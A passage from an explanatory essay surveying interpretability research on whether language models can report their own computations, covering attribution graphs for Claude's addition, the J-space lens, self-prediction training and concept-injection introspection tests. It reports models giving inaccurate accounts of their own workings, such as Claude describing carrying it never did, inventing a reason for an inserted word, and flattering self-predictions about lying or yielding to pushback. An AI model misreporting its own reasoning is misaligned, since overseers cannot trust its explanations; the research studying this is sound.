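They also trained the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Even after it had seen 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. To see what law the predictions followed, the researchers applied symbolic regression, a computer search through combinations of operations such as addition, multiplication and sine for a formula that fits the data. The true law is

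F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For five samples of the network's predictions, the search returned five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

None of the five equations contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

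Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Taken literally, this claim goes too far, because the samples came from a single fine-tuned network and a search for a formula can return almost anything when no simple formula fits. The five results may be five bad descriptions of one complicated function. The oracle's success shows that the search works when there is a simple law to find, so the results are still good evidence that the network does not apply Newton's law.

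Another objection is that a planet's path around a much heavier star reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so the network could hardly have learned to represent it. The researchers partly addressed this by including two forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. It did no better on the probe, and the search found a force that falls exponentially with distance instead of with the square of the distance.

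Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn only what they need to predict the next step. The researchers trained several networks on sequences of moves, and the transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. It had been trained to predict the next move, which required knowing only part of the board. In the same way, a network can predict the next point of an orbit without representing force.

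The transformer still learned something useful about the board from pre-training, even though it didn't represent the whole board. It learned to identify which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained transformer.

### What the orbit network can show about chat models

The orbit network shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without using a general law, and that training a model to predict the next token doesn't necessarily teach it one. So if a chat model predicted orbits correctly, we couldn't infer that it had used Newton's law, even if it also stated the law correctly.

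The orbit network's failure doesn't show that chat models lack such laws. That network was not trained on physics texts, and nothing required it to represent force before the researchers asked for it. It outputs only numbers, so it cannot give an explanation to compare with its predictions. A chat model has been trained on text that states Newton's law in many forms and could, in principle, apply the law to new data. Neural networks can also avoid this failure. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravitation from orbits.

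They also ran a small test on three general models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and gave an "outcome" for ten of them. Each model had to fill in the other 440. Each outcome was the strength of the gravitational force at that position, but the prompt didn't include this information.

Someone who thinks of Newton's law can solve the task. The masses are fixed within one solar system, so the force multiplied by the squared distance should be constant. In the published prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome, the force, is 0.00002908. Its squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728.3, so the product is about 0.0212. A second outcome in the prompt gives the same product. At the last listed position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 656.5, so the force should be 0.0212 / 656.5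 ≈ 0.0000323.

Most of the models' predictions were poor. Symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them, although the formulas it found were simpler than those for the orbit network. All three models could surely have stated the law if asked. As in the experiments with definitions and grammar rules, they may have stored the law without retrieving it when making predictions.

But the test covered only five solar systems, and each answer had to contain hundreds of numbers, which encourages shortcuts such as drawing a smooth line between the known values. The researchers also did not repeat the test with a prompt that said the outcomes were forces. That would have shown whether the models failed to recognise where the law applies, or could state the law but not calculate with it, at least over so many points.

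## How does the explanation compare with the computation inside the model?

Several different computations could produce the same predictions, so a formula that fits a model's predictions, like those for the orbit network, may not describe how the model computes them. To judge mechanism match, researchers have to find the activations that lead to an answer and then change them to confirm that they affect it. A team at Anthropic did this for the sum 36 + 59 and also asked the model how it had got the answer.

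### Tracing an answer through the network

The basic technique is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves some of its activations and inserts them into a run on another prompt. If the answer changes to fit the first prompt, those activations carry information that the answer depends on. Yao and colleagues used patching to show that a small set of components in pythia-1b controls the choice between "is" and "are".

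Patching doesn't reveal what the activations represent, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore used a substitute to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The substitute approximates the work of the model's neurons with 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as the state of Texas. The researchers read the texts that activate a feature, then name it. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method and applies it to an 18-layer model.

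For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer. They then remove the weak connections, leaving a diagram called an attribution graph. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to "Austin".

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it on Claude itself, the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". They chose the labels before measuring such effects, so they couldn't adjust a label to fit the result.

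Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those capture a small fraction of what happens in the model. The substitute reproduces Claude's activations imperfectly, and nobody can interpret the errors. The method also takes as given which earlier positions each attention head draws on. In a French prompt that asked for an antonym, a crucial step seemed to work by changing which positions the heads drew on, so the graph left it out.

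### Two paths to 95

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains two parallel paths. The table lists, in order, what the features on each path respond to.

| Path | First | Then | Then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the sum | | Adding something near 57 | Adding something near 36 to something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ends in 9 | Adding a number that ends in 9 | Adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

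The researchers worked out these meanings by recording each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They compare the features in the next-to-last column to entries in a lookup table. Like many people, the model has memorised that 6 plus 9 ends in 5.

Neither path is enough alone. The estimate doesn't separate 95 from 92 or 94, and the last digit also fits 85 and 105. But 95 is the only number that ends in 5 and is close to 92. The estimate can be rough, since any value from 91 to 99 would lead to the same answer. Each path can raise the probability of every answer that fits it, and 95 gets support from both, so the model doesn't have to compare the candidates one by one.

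The best evidence that Claude itself uses the lookup features comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude predicted the correct year of publication, 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

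### The schoolbook account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the sum in conversation and told it to answer in one word. It answered "95", and the graph for this answer contained the same kinds of features as before. When they then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?", Claude described the method taught in schools.

| Claude's account | What the graph contains |
|---|---|
| "I added the ones (6+9=15)" | A lookup feature for 6 and 9, which leads to a sum ending in 5 |
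| "carried the 1" | No carrying step |
| "added the tens (3+5+1=9)" | An estimate of the whole sum |

The account is correct as arithmetic and predicts the right answer. Its first step roughly matches the mechanism, but the other two don't. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on a 1 carried from the ones column, whereas in the graph the size of the sum comes from a separate path that uses both full numbers.

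The two methods should also produce different errors. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, and can make this mistake only when the ones digits add up to at least ten. Someone who combines a correct last digit with a bad estimate may get 85 or 105, and can make this kind of mistake even with a sum like 31 + 52, where there is nothing to carry. The model's wrong answers, unlike its right ones, could therefore help to distinguish the methods.

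Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions, so the explanation didn't have to match the method. This is plausible, but the graph for the conversation doesn't show where the explanation came from, because it starts from the answer "95" and not from the words of the explanation. It does show that the answer didn't come from carrying.

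The question was also ambiguous. A parent who works out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1 may still teach a child to carry, because the child needs a method that always works. Claude may likewise have explained how to do the sum instead of reporting how it had done it. Its "I added" is false as a report, but chat models often use the first person when working through an example. A clearer question would ask how the model reached the answer before it wrote any steps, and might offer both methods as options. Even then, a correct answer from a newer model would be weak evidence that it can report its own computation, because descriptions of this circuit have been online since March 2025 and may be in its training text.

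How well an explanation matches the computation also depends on whether the model writes it before or after the answer. Claude gave its answer first, so the carrying it described afterwards could not have produced that answer. Suppose a user instead asks for the working first, and the model writes that 6 + 9 = 15 and that 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Each number it writes becomes input to later forward passes, so when the model reaches the answer, it only has to combine the 9 and the 5 already in the text. The written steps may then produce the answer, even if each small sum still relies on a lookup feature. In that case the explanation about carrying would be fairly accurate, although it is a poor account of how the model produced the one-word answer.

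This isn't guaranteed, since the model could compute 95 directly, without using what it has written. A researcher could check by changing the first step to 6 + 9 = 14 and seeing whether the model then answers 94. In the loan experiment, most recommendations stayed the same when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality but kept the reasoning, which suggests that written reasoning often affects the answer.

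### A closer match in grammar

The subject-verb agreement circuit in pythia-1b is closer to the textbook rule than Claude's method of addition is to the textbook method. Information about whether the subject noun is singular or plural reaches the verb's position and changes the probabilities of "is" and "are", roughly in line with the grammar rule.

Part of the reason is that the agreement rule specifies which information decides the verb but not how the model gets from that information to the verb, so many different circuits would fit it. Carrying is a procedure, and a model can fail to match it at any step. If Claude had explained only why 36 + 59 ends in 5, by saying that 6 + 9 does, its explanation would have matched the graph. A vague explanation is therefore more likely to match the mechanism than a detailed one, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how the model works.

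The textbook rule matches the circuit less closely in detail, because the circuit seems to treat the singular as the default. For "key" and "keys", the circuit still gives the same verbs as the textbook rule. The two might differ for "The sheep on the hill", because "sheep" has the same form in the singular and plural. The textbook rule allows "is" or "are", but the circuit might favour "is". This prediction is untested, and the model could also have learned from its training text how writers usually use "sheep".

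Some details of the computation would be strange in any explanation. A few of the neurons at the verb's position work against agreement, and GPT-2 handles subjects next to the verb partly by a separate mechanism. An English speaker would never mention these details, and a learner has no use for them. An engineer might find them useful, because components that work against the rule could help explain the model's errors.

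The models with well-studied agreement circuits are base models, which don't answer questions about their grammar. The available evidence on chat models is about the related question of whether the grammatical information a model uses is in a form it can also report.

### Representations that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

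Their method measures what happens when a researcher slightly changes the activations h at some layer and position. The change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final activations, both there and at later positions. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes this effect. The researchers computed it for a thousand texts and averaged the results:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

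To read an activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own last step, a matrix W that turns final activations into a score for each token:

word list = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model output. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. Averaging over many texts is necessary because an activation may lead to a word in one context for reasons specific to that context.

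So each token has its own direction among the possible activations. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that combine a small number of these directions, usually at most 25. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

The contents of the J-space affect what the model reports. In one test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model said "Rugby". The researchers had designed their method to find representations linked to speech, so they also represented each concept in another way, using the activations that arise when someone asks the model about it. They split this representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The part inside made up only 6–7% of the representation,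 but swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger part outside at the same strength.

The J-space also holds results that the model uses but doesn't state. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appeared in the lens, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step like this, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

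But a model can use information that doesn't appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages with lines of a fixed width. To continue such a passage, it has to register how long the lines are. The model broke its own lines at about the right width, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the model answered "46" and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The same exchange now changed the answer to "65". Tests with eleven passages gave the same overall pattern.

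The information was available in both cases, but it entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or use it for something unusual, such as giving the number's first letter.

### Grammar with these representations blocked

The researchers blocked part of the J-space to see what depends on it. They removed the ten most active word directions at each position across a range of layers. They kept the direction for any word the model was about to say, because removing it would have interfered with the answer itself.

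The damage was selective. Accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero when the researchers blocked the widest range of layers. Translation, summaries and sonnets fell well below the standard of an intact Haiku 4.5. But the model did about as well as before at judging the sentiment of a text, extracting answers from a passage and deciding whether English sentences are acceptable. The acceptability test used sentences from CoLA, a collection labelled by linguists. Performance on mathematical problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. This fits the suggestion that writing out the carries can replace some of the internal computation in addition.

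Another experiment used passages in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions. The model then called the language French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence that interrupted the Spanish. The results were much the same for eight passages.

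Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that the J-space is not involved in using correct grammar. The experiments support this for ordinary text, but they are less complete than the summary suggests. The summary describes the blocking as "deleting the J-space entirely", but the researchers removed ten directions at a time, out of around 25 that are typically active. In a related experiment on descriptions of experience, removing more directions or blocking later layers tended to make the text less coherent. CoLA covers many kinds of error, but one overall acceptability score doesn't show how blocking affects the choice between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

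The model could still judge whether sentences were acceptable after the blocking, although judging a sentence is an explicit task and might be expected to depend on reportable representations more than writing does. In the Spanish passages, it could likewise still notice a French sentence after the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French", but it could no longer name the language. The important division may therefore lie between detecting that something is wrong and saying what it is, rather than between using a language and answering questions about it. To test this for grammar, the researchers would have had to ask for the rule as well as the verdict.

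They did look at a few grammatical categories. In one example, the next word of a passage had to be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, the model chose "unacceptable", and "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When asked to name the word's part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage. An example about tense showed the same pattern. Another example concerned the grammatical number of an upcoming clause, which is closer to subject-verb agreement. But the model's next word was "abstained", which has the same form after singular and plural subjects, so the word alone doesn't show that the model used the number.

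The evidence on tense is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space part of the model's activations and built a probe for tense from what remained. When the model read a past-tense sentence, the probe's score rose by about six standard deviations, although "past" stayed far down the lens's list. When it read a present-tense sentence with an instruction to imagine it in the past, "past" moved up the list but the probe's score barely changed. So the model represents the tense of a sentence mostly outside the J-space, and the word "past" can enter the J-space even when the sentence isn't in the past tense. A model that draws on the J-space to describe a sentence could in principle describe it wrongly while processing its grammar correctly.

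### Reservations from two neuroscientists

The idea of a workspace comes from a theory of human consciousness. In this theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised, unconscious systems, and we become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, comment on the results at Anthropic's invitation. They developed the neural version of the theory, so they have an interest in finding it confirmed. They call the discovery a landmark but also list differences between the J-space and the human workspace.

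- **Entry.** In people, information enters consciousness abruptly, in an all-or-nothing way. The first draft that Dehaene and Naccache saw didn't show this for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues then tested inputs that blended two country names. The early layers reflected the blend, while from about a third of the way through the network the activations settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still consider the point not fully demonstrated.
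- **Capacity.** Human working memory holds three or four items, compared with about 25 active words in the J-space. Many of those words overlap in meaning, however. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at once, and one or two in any single layer.
- **Anatomy.** The theory predicts special neurons with long connections. In Claude, the same units carry both the J-space and everything else.
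- **Lasting activity.** Loops in the brain can sustain a thought without new input. A forward pass has no such loops, although successive layers, and the text the model writes and rereads, may partly make up for this.

They also point out that the model has a different sense of self and lacks a body and a lasting memory for events. These differences count against treating Claude's workspace as equivalent to a human one. They matter less for explanations, because a system could report its own states accurately without being conscious, and conscious people often misreport theirs.

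Dehaene and Naccache write that human introspection is largely restricted to slow, step-by-step thought, and that people often invent accounts of the rest. They suspect the same holds for the J-space and cite the addition case as an example, though they say the evidence is still thin. In their view, what the model reports about adding has "little to do with" how it got the result. This is slightly too strong, because the first step of Claude's account has a counterpart in the graph. The link to the J-space is also a guess, because the addition study used an older model and a different method, and it didn't establish whether the features for "near 92" or "ends in 5" were reportable.

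### Why a model can apply a rule that it cannot report

The addition and workspace studies suggest that reporting a result is easier than reporting how the model got it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without written steps. The values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in that order, each in a later layer, and activation patching confirmed that the model used them at about those depths. If asked, a model might well be able to report that it went through 21 and 42, but those values don't show how it added 4 and 17. That depends on the weights, which a forward pass applies but cannot access as information.

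The lookup features leave traces in the activations, but attention heads would have to carry those traces forward to the explanation. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that are particularly good at carrying the contents of the J-space from one position to another. In one experiment, they inserted a concept into the activations while the model read a question, then asked it what it had detected. The model named the concept in 54% of trials. Switching off the best 1% of these heads reduced the figure to 9%, whereas switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it. In ordinary text, switching off the best heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions. So the model seems to rely on these heads to report what is in its activations, but to need them much less for ordinary writing. If "near 92" isn't in a form that these heads carry well, the model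 may have used the estimate and still be unable to mention it.

A person who can't report how they reached an answer might say "I don't know, it just came to me". A chat model can usually give a standard explanation instead, because its training text contains one for almost any sum or sentence. The user then can't tell that the model is unable to report how it produced the answer.

Explanations of grammar may mix the two sources. Suppose a model writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and explains that the subject is plural and that verbs agree with their subjects. The number of the subject could enter the J-space when someone asks about it, as the length of a line does. The statement that the subject is plural would then draw on the same kind of information that the model used to choose the verb, while the rule about agreement could come straight from grammar books. Even the statement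 about the subject needn't come from the earlier choice, because the model can reread "keys" and work out its number again.

The lens may make the gap look wider than it is. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they are related. If "plural", "subject" and "verb" all appeared in the list, we still couldn't tell whether the model represents the rule that connects them. The lens may also miss the form in which a model represents some concepts. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one number word for another in questions about numbers, none of the 48 attempts at normal strength produced the expected answer. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong directions for them. The model may therefore still be able to report something that doesn't appear in the lens.

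Addition is a better test than grammar here because the estimate never appears in the text, so the model can't recover it by rereading. Researchers could ask Claude for the approximate size of the sum it had in mind, then change the features for "near 92" at the position where it answered, while leaving the written "95" in place. If its report of the estimate changed, the report would depend on the computation. If it didn't, the model would probably be reconstructing the estimate from the question and the answer, as any other reader could.

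## Does a model know its own rules better than an outsider does, and can it be trained to explain them?

Researchers can also test self-knowledge without looking inside the network. They give two models the same evidence about how one of them behaves, ask both to predict or explain that behaviour, and check whether the model being described does better than the other. Song and colleagues found no such advantage in judgments of grammar, but they had not trained their models to report on themselves.

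### Training an outsider on the same evidence

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer hypothetical questions about their own output. In one example, the model has to name the second character of the response it would give if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it writes "Fuji" when given that text in a separate conversation, the right answer is "u". They asked about a property of the output because a model could produce the output itself by ignoring the hypothetical and completing the text. Other questions asked whether the model would give an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

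To see whether Llama 3.1 70B had privileged access, the researchers trained it on 30,000 such questions about itself and trained GPT-4o on the same number about Llama. Both models then predicted Llama's behaviour on six sets of tasks not included in the training. The researchers also ran the experiment with the models' roles swapped.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
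|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't simply be due to one model being more capable. More data would probably not have helped the outsider, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The models did need training to predict themselves well. Before training, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly only 32.6% of the time, and the untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

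The models also learned something about how likely each of their possible answers was, although the training examples showed only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect prediction of the second letter would give "a" a probability of 70% and "e" 30%. In a test with animal names, training on a model's own behaviour reduced the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3.

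In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to hypothetical questions. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about its old behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to explain themselves. As the models' behaviour drifted, their explanations matched the new behaviour better than the behaviour they had been trained to explain.

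### Predicting an answer without knowing the rule

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Some layers would compute "Fuji", as they would for the ordinary prompt, and later layers would then pick out the "u". GPT-4o cannot run Llama's weights, so it has to guess what Llama would write. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed on longer outputs. When predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer, presumably because a single forward pass cannot simulate a whole story.

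Self-simulation would give a model accurate information about its answers but not about the reasons for them. A model could correctly predict that it would write "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" by computing the verb in the usual way, without identifying the plural noun "keys" as the reason.

The advantage disappeared when the question was closer to asking about causes. Binder and colleagues had Llama and GPT-4o predict whether Llama would change its answer if a user replied "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o's were 76.5% accurate.

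Unlike Song and colleagues, Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were, so a near-copy of Llama might have predicted Llama's answers almost as well as Llama did.

### Training a model to describe its internals

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain a model's internal computation as well as its output. They call the model that writes the explanations the explainer and the model it describes the target. They used established interpretability methods to get the correct answers for three kinds of explanation.

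| What the explainer must say | Example | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which texts activate a feature | "City names" | Descriptions that software had written from texts that activate the feature |
| What activation patching does to the answer | Whether "Paris is the capital of" leads to "Italy" after the researchers insert activations from "Rome is the capital of" | Carrying out the patch |
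| What removing a hint does to the answer | Whether the answer to a multiple-choice question changes without "Hint: B" | Running the target without the hint |

The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a few recurring components. To ask about a feature, the researchers inserted the list of numbers representing it into the explainer's prompt in place of a token. They fine-tuned only the explainer, so even when a model explained "itself", a fine-tuned copy was describing the original.

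The main experiment used the base model Llama 3.1 8B as the target. A separate model used each description to predict where the feature would be active in new texts. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activity, multiplied by 100. The researchers trained the explainers only on features but also tested them on whole activations.

| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
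|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its chat version | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with help in converting activations | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| No explainer, only the description of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues found that the small Llama model explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger Llama explained it, and they conclude that privileged access improves explanations. But the small model's predecessor explained it just as well, to within half a point. The advantage therefore extends to any model whose activations resemble those of the model being explained.

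The results for Llama 70B support the same conclusion. Its activations differ in size from the smaller model's, so it needed a conversion step to read them. When the researchers trained this step in advance to align the two models' activations, Llama 70B's score on whole activations nearly tripled, so much of its difficulty evidently came from translating the activations.

A model that already shares the target's code also needs fewer training examples. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score on features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score. This is a practical reason to train a model to explain itself, even if a closely related model could explain it equally well.

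The patching results look like a clearer case of self-knowledge. After training, Llama exactly predicted 48.6% of its own outcomes, while Qwen predicted 41.7% of Llama's. Qwen predicted 64.0% of its own outcomes, while Llama predicted 54.1% of Qwen's. Without training, neither model got more than about 5% right.

However, when the researchers left the inserted activation out of the question, Llama still scored 45.2% on itself and Qwen 59.9%. Each model predicted itself better without the activation than the other model predicted it with the activation. Half the inserted activations didn't change the target's answer, so a model that can predict its usual answer can do well on those cases without knowing what the activation does. Much of each model's advantage on itself may therefore come from the kind of self-prediction that Binder and colleagues studied.

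### The same two models, with and without an advantage

The hint experiment used Qwen3 8B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often each explainer correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

| Target | Explained by Llama | Explained by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen | 14.6% | 62.7% |

If models explain themselves better than others can, each target should be its own best explainer. This was true of Qwen but not of Llama. Li and colleagues instead point out that each explainer did better on itself than on the other model. This is weaker evidence, but it is still some evidence, because if one target were simply easier to explain, both explainers should have done better on that target.

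In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) later trained the same two models to explain a much wider range of behaviour. They had another model search responses to real users' prompts for something unexpected, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

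The researchers used such experiments as training data. The model read its original conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen and Llama on identical data about Qwen, and did the same with data about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

In the main experiments, training substantially improved both Qwen3 8B and a much larger Qwen model. They also got better at judging the influence of hints, which the training data had not targeted. But they only roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations and had no special training. A user could therefore have got a similarly good explanation of Qwen's odd behaviour by asking Claude.

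Training models to write explanations in their own words was less successful. When asked why it had given an answer, the larger Qwen model correctly said whether a hint had influenced it 68% of the time, up from 59% before training, but the smaller one did not improve. On other behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak models predict the effect of an edit but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often wrong.

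### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies were mostly about different things. An explainer describing a feature has to interpret a list of numbers that means little to a model with different activations. When predicting the effect of an edit, though, it can read the target's conversation, which an outsider can read just as well. For example, any competent programmer who sees Gemma's mistake might suspect the names "max" and "min".

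But a hint is part of the prompt and its effect is on behaviour, so the results on hints do conflict. Karvonen and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed, since Binder and colleagues found no privileged access and Li and colleagues did.

One possible reason is that Li's explainers received the question and the hint, but apparently not the target's answer. They had to work out what the target would say, which is easier for a model that can simulate itself. In the later study, the conversation already contained the answer. This explanation fits the scores for predicting only whether Llama's answer would change, where Llama and Qwen were about equal (58.2 and 59.4). It fits less well for predicting changes in Qwen's answers, where Qwen still beat Llama by 73.4 to 52.4. Researchers could test this by repeating the hint experiment with the target's answer in the prompt.

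Models without such training may be even less accurate about themselves. Blandfort (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would, for example, give in to a user's pushback or lie under pressure, then measured what they did. Across nine sets of tests, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models were given the exact test items, but asking how "capable AI agents in general" would behave gave 0.28. Asking about "you" mainly made the predictions more flattering.

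*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides some evidence that a model knows its own rules better than an outsider does. It compared a model's explanation of its answer with an explanation by another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was consistently more useful for predicting its answers to related questions. But the other model always came from a different family, so the advantage may well come from the explainer's similarity to the model being explained, rather than from self-knowledge. For example, one model might tend to focus on income when it assesses loans, and another on employment. If each cites its usual factor when explaining any decision, it can describe itself fairly well without examining how it decided.

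In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues argue that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether models could estimate their own temperature, the setting that determines how randomly the software picks each token. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, models estimated their own temperature no better than that of other models. A correct estimate might therefore come from noticing how erratic a text is, which any reader can do.

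### Can a model notice a change in its activations?

Researchers can leave the outsider with no evidence by changing something inside the model that never appears in the text. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes a method for this called concept injection. To find a pattern for "all caps", for example, the researchers compared Claude's activations on a prompt in capital letters with those on a control prompt. In an unrelated conversation, they told Claude that they might inject a "thought", added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and related it to loudness or shouting.

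Claude succeeded only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings. It noticed nothing if the injection was too weak, and gave incoherent answers or hallucinated if the injection was too strong. After an injection of "dust", it reported "a tiny speck", as if it had seen one. But it almost never reported a thought when none had been injected, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a false positive rate of about 0%.

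Injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to talk about it, so naming the concept is weak evidence of introspection. Anthropic puts more weight on cases where Claude said that something was unusual before it mentioned the concept, because it could not yet have inferred the injection from its own words.

The amount of priming also matters. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Claude Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection, compared with 20% without one. The injection made a "yes" more likely, but a "yes" was weak evidence of an injection.

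In another experiment, closer to an ordinary request for an explanation, the researchers put the word "bread" into Claude's answer to a question about a crooked painting, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually apologised and called it an accident. But when they had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, Claude said the word was intentional and gave a reason involving a short story. Its answer about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text, although the reason it gave was invented.

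### Surface cues and general anomalies

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such experiments don't establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, they require that the report depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone, and that it come from a representation that is about those states. They illustrate the second condition with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The program could detect interventions reliably without monitoring its states in any richer sense.

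One line of research fails the first condition because the model could have used surface cues to label the sentences. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, which seemed to show that it could monitor its activations. But the sentences described everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her", and some of the labels largely followed whether the action was wrong.

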